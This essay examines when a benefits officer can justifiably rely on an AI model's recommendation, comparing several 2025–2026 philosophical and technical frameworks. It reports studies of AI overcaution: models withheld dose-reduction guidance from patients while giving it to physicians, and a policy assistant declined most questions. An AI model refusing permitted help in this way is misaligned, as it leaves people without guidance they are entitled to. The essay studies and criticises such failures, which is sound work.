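Suppose a benefit goes to anyone who earns less than $1,000 in the month of the claim. A claimant who lost a job at the end of June applies for September, having earned $14,400 over the past twelve months but nothing since June. A model's report to a benefits officer lists the claimant as ineligible because an income of $1,200 a month is over the limit. That figure is the year's earnings divided by twelve, but only September's earnings count, so the claimant is eligible. The officer doesn't know this yet. Australia's robodebt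 scheme involved a similar mistake, spreading people's annual income evenly over the year.

### Limits, grounds and what people know

Philosophers who write about trustworthy witnesses usually require them to be competent and attentive to what the listener needs. Karnatak and colleagues adapt both requirements to generative AI. They assume that a system is accurate and add three conditions for relying on a particular output: epistemic humility, epistemic access and resistance to epistemic injustice.

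| Condition | What the system must do | Example in the September claim |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | Signal its limits in a way the user can act on | Warn that the file has no September payslip and say where to get one |
| Humility | Maintain those signals through the conversation | Repeat the warning when the officer asks whether it is sure |
| Access | Link each claim to evidence the user can verify | Show the earnings record behind the $1,200 and the division by twelve |
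| Access | Let users inspect how it chose its sources | List the payslips and rules it found, including those it didn't use |
| Access | Let users challenge and correct the output | Accept September's earnings from the officer and recalculate |
| Resistance to injustice | Give evidence the same weight whatever a person's apparent identity | Reach the same answer if the claimant has a different name |
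| Resistance to injustice | Treat people without official status as having knowledge and needs that count | Take account of the claimant's statement that the job ended in June |

Here, the link between the $1,200 and its source would probably be enough. An officer who saw the division by twelve would recognise the mistake, because officers know which month counts.

One of the paper's case analyses covers IatroBench, Gringras's 2026 test of medical advice from AI models. Six models answered questions about 60 clinical scenarios, ten times each. For 22 scenarios, Gringras presented the same clinical facts both as a patient's question and as a physician's. The five models in this comparison gave physicians more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem received a generic referral.

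Karnatak and colleagues see possible failures of all three conditions. Whether the models gave users the guidance they needed depended partly on the users' professional status. Patients could not tell whether a model lacked information or was withholding it, what it had withheld, or how to challenge the refusal. An automated judge found no harm from withheld help in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful, so a standard safety test might have counted these refusals as successes. The benefits office would have the same problem if its model explained the appeals process to officers but told claimants only to contact their local office.

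### Whether all three conditions are necessary

In this framework, a good score on one condition cannot make up for failure on another. Karnatak and colleagues argue that a system could meet any two conditions and still have a distinct defect from lacking the third. This shows that the conditions differ, but not that each is necessary, since reliance on a source can be justified despite a defect.

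Measuring instruments are a counterexample to the access condition. A nurse can't ask a blood glucose meter why it shows a particular number, but has good reason to believe the reading if the meter has performed well in tests. Karnatak and colleagues say their framework applies less to low-stakes data points and operational signals, but a glucose reading can be a matter of life and death. Their framework also covers decision-support systems whose outputs people treat as advice, so a thoroughly tested program that printed only "eligible" or "ineligible" would fail the access condition, however accurate it was.

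Access seems unnecessary when the tests closely match the case. Some humility is harder to do without, but a meter's manual can provide part of it by stating the range over which the meter works.

Instruments should also work equally well for different groups of people. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, more often give falsely high readings for patients with darker skin, so good average accuracy is not enough reason to rely on them for those patients. Equal treatment seems to require reliability on the right kind of case, which testers are better placed to check than users. Karnatak and colleagues cite an audit in which Wilson and Caliskan changed the names on otherwise identical résumés. The models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of the racial comparisons, a bias that nobody could have detected from a single ranking.

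Listening to claimants bears more directly on whether the officer's belief is justified, because claimants know things the file may omit, such as when a job ended. Claimants may also deserve a hearing out of fairness when the officer already has the right answer, but that doesn't affect whether the officer's belief is justified.

The three conditions are therefore better as defaults than as strict requirements. Most offices have no test results that closely match the claim they are assessing, and without such results, an officer needs to see the grounds for the claim. The framework sets no minimum thresholds, so each institution decides how much access or humility is enough.

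Too much caution also causes problems. Karnatak also worked on AVA-AI, which answers policy questions from a library of reports. When the library held about 50 reports, the system declined 40% to 70% of questions, and users took this as a sign that it couldn't do much. With more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users began to read a refusal as a judgment about the evidence. Karnatak and colleagues recommend "calibrated friction", which slows users down in proportion to the risk of relying on an output. For example, the benefits software could make the officer open the September payslip before refusing a claim. Making the officer check a poorly calibrated confidence score would make matters worse.

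### Testing whether a recommendation is stable

Some decisions, such as whether a claimant had a good reason to leave a job, are partly a matter of judgment and have no answer that anyone can look up. For such decisions, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes measuring how well a model's preference holds up when the question changes. The paper defines a recommendation's warrant as the range of situations in which the recommendation has support, and estimates that range with four groups of tests. The September claim does have a right answer, so it is useful for seeing what the tests can miss.

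| Test | Example | Category if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question ten more times | "Should the office refuse or approve this claim?" | No Warrant |
| Change the presentation but not the decision | "Should the office approve or refuse this claim?" | No Warrant |
| Narrow the situation | Add that the claimant has earned nothing since June | Conditional Warrant |
| Broaden or shift the situation | Ask about another benefit with the same income limit | Basic Warrant |

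A recommendation that never changes receives Strong Warrant, and a single change is enough to fail a test.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the procedure on seven models with 100 everyday choices, such as whether a motorcycle or a train is safer. GPT-5.6-sol did best, with 36 recommendations rated Strong and 25 rated No Warrant. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had 81 rated No Warrant. The tests also showed that a model's stated confidence can hide unstable answers. Two models reported 100% confidence when asked whether a musician should prefer selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, then changed their answers when the question was repeated or presented differently.

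The researchers tested whether the categories were meaningful with 40 more questions, whose expected categories experts had written or reviewed beforehand. Six models matched the expected category 30% to 60% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Vardi and Sedoc also asked people the original 100 questions. People tended to agree more where a model's recommendation had stronger warrant, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59 for six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.15 and could be due to chance.

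Agreement among people is weak evidence of accuracy, since many people can share a misconception. People can also disagree when a model's recommendations are stable. They split 12 to 10 on whether an electric car or a train uses energy more efficiently per person, while both Claude models' recommendations received Strong Warrant.

The pass rule is also strict, because a single stray answer to any of about 30 follow-up questions fails the recommendation. If a model had an independent 2% chance of a stray answer on each question, a well-supported recommendation would pass only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). Vardi and Sedoc suggest repeating individual questions to separate stray answers from persistent ones.

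A more serious problem is a model that is stable and wrong. Suppose the benefits model always divides annual earnings by twelve. It would recommend refusing the September claim every time, in either wording, even when the input states that the claimant has earned nothing since June. The recommendation could still receive Strong Warrant. If wrong answers that come from a fixed rule are as stable as right ones, stability has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the officer cannot use it to judge whether the recommendation is right.

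Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could receive Strong Warrant for everything. They suggest that organisations look for models whose categories are uniformly high or low across very different decisions. This check would miss the averaging model if its answers varied on questions of judgment and it was wrong only about people whose earnings had changed.

The tests would be more useful with a less rigid model. If the model switched to approving the claim when told that the earnings stopped in June, the officer would know to check that fact. Vardi and Sedoc treat the category as one input to a decision and say that a high-stakes or irreversible decision may need more scrutiny.

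### Understanding within an officer's own field

The officer knows the benefit rules and could work out the answer, which in Hila's account creates a duty to do so. Hila distinguishes reliable transmission, which passes on true information, from reflective knowledge, which includes understanding why the information is true. People must have reflective knowledge in the fields where they have professional authority. Elsewhere they may rely on others, provided they keep evaluating how reliable their sources are. The officer should therefore understand how the income test applies to the claimant, but does not need to be able to reproduce a doctor's assessment of a back injury in a disability claim.

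To protect this kind of understanding, Hila proposes norms at three levels:

1. **Individuals.** Users learn what an LLM is and how it can help or harm them, then resist taking a quick answer in place of understanding. The officer would read the income rule before accepting the model's conclusion.
2. **Institutions.** Public bodies such as libraries, along with private organisations, publish guidance and encourage people to approve of good uses and disapprove of harmful ones. The benefits office might expect officers to explain each refusal in their own words.
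3. **Binding constraints.** Organisations or legislators prohibit harmful uses, and developers build in rules of conversation that steer users towards understanding. A law could bar refusals that rest only on a model's output. Hila urges caution about legislation.

An officer who followed the first norm would catch the averaging mistake. But following it takes self-control, which is hard for someone with forty claims to decide by the end of the day. The second and third levels could help by giving officers time and requiring an explanation. None of the three specifies how much evidence a particular refusal needs.

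Hila's premise that models only transmit what people have already established also now looks wrong, since the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was new. The distinction between having an answer and understanding it still holds, because mathematicians could verify that counterexample before anyone could explain it.

### Records and institutions behind the answer

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research give institutions part of the responsibility for establishing trust. They note that people trust human experts partly because of arrangements such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty. They argue that AI systems that gather and produce knowledge with little supervision would need similar support.

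The proposed standards call for AI systems to demonstrate competence, behave honestly and seek the truth, and be falsifiable. A falsifiable system must present its claims so that people can show them to be wrong, which includes stating the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold. For the September claim, the model might add that the claimant would be eligible if September's earnings alone counted. The officer could check that statement against the rule immediately, whether or not it reflected how the model reached its answer.

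Marchal and colleagues' technical proposals concern provenance, the record of where information came from and what happened to it. Each system would carry secure credentials identifying its developer and version, and systems that exchange information would log their requests and replies. If one program fetched the earnings data and another applied the rule, the officer could trace the $1,200 back through both. But the division by twelve could still be wrong even if the record were complete and authentic. They also warn that these identity records could enable surveillance, a concern for people who must disclose their finances to get help.

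Some of the institutional proposals deal with mistakes that individual officers miss. The public would help decide what error rate is unacceptable before a system works by itself in a high-stakes field. Developers would publicly log significant updates and retract outputs that proved false. If a claimant won an appeal because of the averaging mistake, a good correction process would reopen every other refusal that rested on the same calculation. This would reduce the harm from each mistake and produce evidence about the system's reliability, though it would not justify the officer's original belief.

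Marchal and colleagues suggest that a "verifier" system could settle disagreements between two other systems. It would add independent support only if it did not share their errors. Marchal and colleagues also accept that long explanations can overwhelm users or make them overconfident, but they don't say how much detail an officer should see.

### Whether a model can be an authority

These proposals leave open whether the officer should ever defer to a model as people defer to experts. By the usual definition, an authority in a field knows or understands much more about it than a novice does. This definition appears to exclude models if knowledge requires beliefs and models have none.

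Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, describes two attempts to show how relying on AI output could be justified. The first, by Hauswald (2025), would change the definition so that a user can defer to a model by treating its outputs as indicators of the truth, provided they are reliably related to the truth. The second, by He and Yang (2025), adapts Reid's view of testimony. On their account, a belief based on an artificial statement is justified, unless something counts against it, if the system robustly displays artificial counterparts of truthfulness and caution. The benefits model fails that test if it regularly gives firm answers without the relevant month's payslip. Under Hauswald's account, whether a user can defer to the model depends on how reliable it is for claims like this one.

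Mizrahi rejects both routes. One of his arguments is that if LLMs are "bullshit machines", their outputs do not deserve the respect people owe an authority. In philosophy, bullshit is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The argument is weak if it infers unreliability from this lack of concern, since a thermometer can be reliable without any concern for truth.

Mizrahi also argues that LLMs can't take responsibility for what they produce. Sparrow et al. (2025) similarly conclude in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where someone accepts responsibility for them. This is a sensible rule for action in a benefits office, because a claimant who loses rent money needs someone to answer for the decision. It is less convincing as a rule about belief, because the model's answers don't become more likely to be true when a manager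 signs a form accepting responsibility for them. Responsibility does affect the evidence indirectly, by giving the manager a reason to have the model tested.

Even if a model were an authority, the officer would still have to decide what to do with other evidence. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons, not be added to them. Others hold that it should be added to the rest of the evidence. Suppose the officer has noticed a letter in the file confirming that the job ended in June. It would be a mistake to set the letter aside because the model has a better overall record, since the model may not have taken the letter into account. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that people have no obligation to rely on highly accurate AI in this way, because accuracy doesn't amount to genuine expertise. The officer can reach the same practical conclusion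 without settling what expertise is, because the letter is good evidence either way.

### Trusting a system because of its record

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed computational reliabilism in 2018 to explain why scientists may trust computer simulations whose steps nobody can follow. Under this theory, people can trust an opaque system if they have evidence that it is reliable. That evidence comes from verification and validation, robustness tests, the history of successes and failures with similar methods, and expert knowledge. Durán later applied the theory to medical AI with Karin Jongsma.

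Validating the benefits model would mean comparing its recommendations with carefully reviewed claims. Vardi and Sedoc's variations could serve as robustness tests, although Durán and Formanek would not rely on them alone. Experts in benefits law could check whether the system applies the right rule. The redraft of Rule 707 would, in exceptional circumstances, allow similar evidence to replace an expert.

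The usual objection is that a good general record may not cover the case at hand. Suppose reviewers examine 200 claims that the model recommended refusing and find that it was right about 190, or 95%. Suppose also that 20 of the 200 claimants had earnings that changed during the year, and that all ten mistakes were in this group. The model was then right only half the time for claimants like the one applying for September. If wrongly refusing a claim is four times as bad as wrongly paying one, the officer needs to be 80% sure before refusing, and the model's record for this group falls short of that.

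A computational reliabilist can reply that the office should have used the narrower figure, which is a good reply when someone already knows which feature matters. Twenty claims are a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval for that group runs from about 27% to 73%, so even this rough result is enough reason for the officer not to refuse. If nobody has thought to separate claimants with irregular earnings, though, the overall figure will look reassuring. Karnatak and colleagues similarly argue that a source can be reliable on average without any sign of where it stops being reliable.

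A record of past use can also mislead. If only one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, the ten mistakes will lead to one successful appeal, and the model will appear right 99.5% of the time. The office would need to review a random sample of refusals, including those nobody contested.

### Where the instructions differ

An officer who has seen the division by twelve should approve the claim under any of these proposals. The proposals differ when a system has only some of the qualities they require. For example, the office might have to choose between two systems. The tested system prints only "ineligible", but it was right in 99% of several thousand reviewed claims very similar to this one. The open system shows the payslips, the rule and its calculation, but nobody has measured its accuracy.

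| Proposal | Tested system without reasons | Open system without tests |
|---|---|---|
| Karnatak and colleagues | Don't rely on it, because nobody can inspect or contest its grounds | Check the grounds, and don't rely on the output alone |
| Vardi and Sedoc | Vary the question and investigate any change in the answer | Do the same |
| Hila | Work out the claimant's eligibility from the rule | Do the same, using the calculation as a guide |
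| Marchal and colleagues | Don't rely on it until it gives reasons that people can challenge | Don't rely on it until it has shown its competence |
| Computational reliabilism | Rely on it | Don't rely on its word |
| Sparrow et al. | Act on it only if someone accepts responsibility for its output | Do the same |

If the officer can open the September payslip in a minute, a computational reliabilist also has reason to recommend checking it, because the check takes little effort and could prevent a serious mistake. The disagreement over the tested system is therefore smaller than it looks.

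The officer faces a harder choice when eligibility depends on a medical assessment that the officer isn't trained to judge and no doctor is available to review. Under computational reliabilism, the officer could still refuse the claim if the system's record on similar claimants was good enough. Under Karnatak and colleagues' standard, the officer could not, because the officer couldn't inspect or contest the grounds in practice. Hila's account partly supports each position, because it lets people rely on trustworthy sources outside their own field but also requires transparency and human oversight when an LLM contributes to a decision. The tested system offers no transparency.
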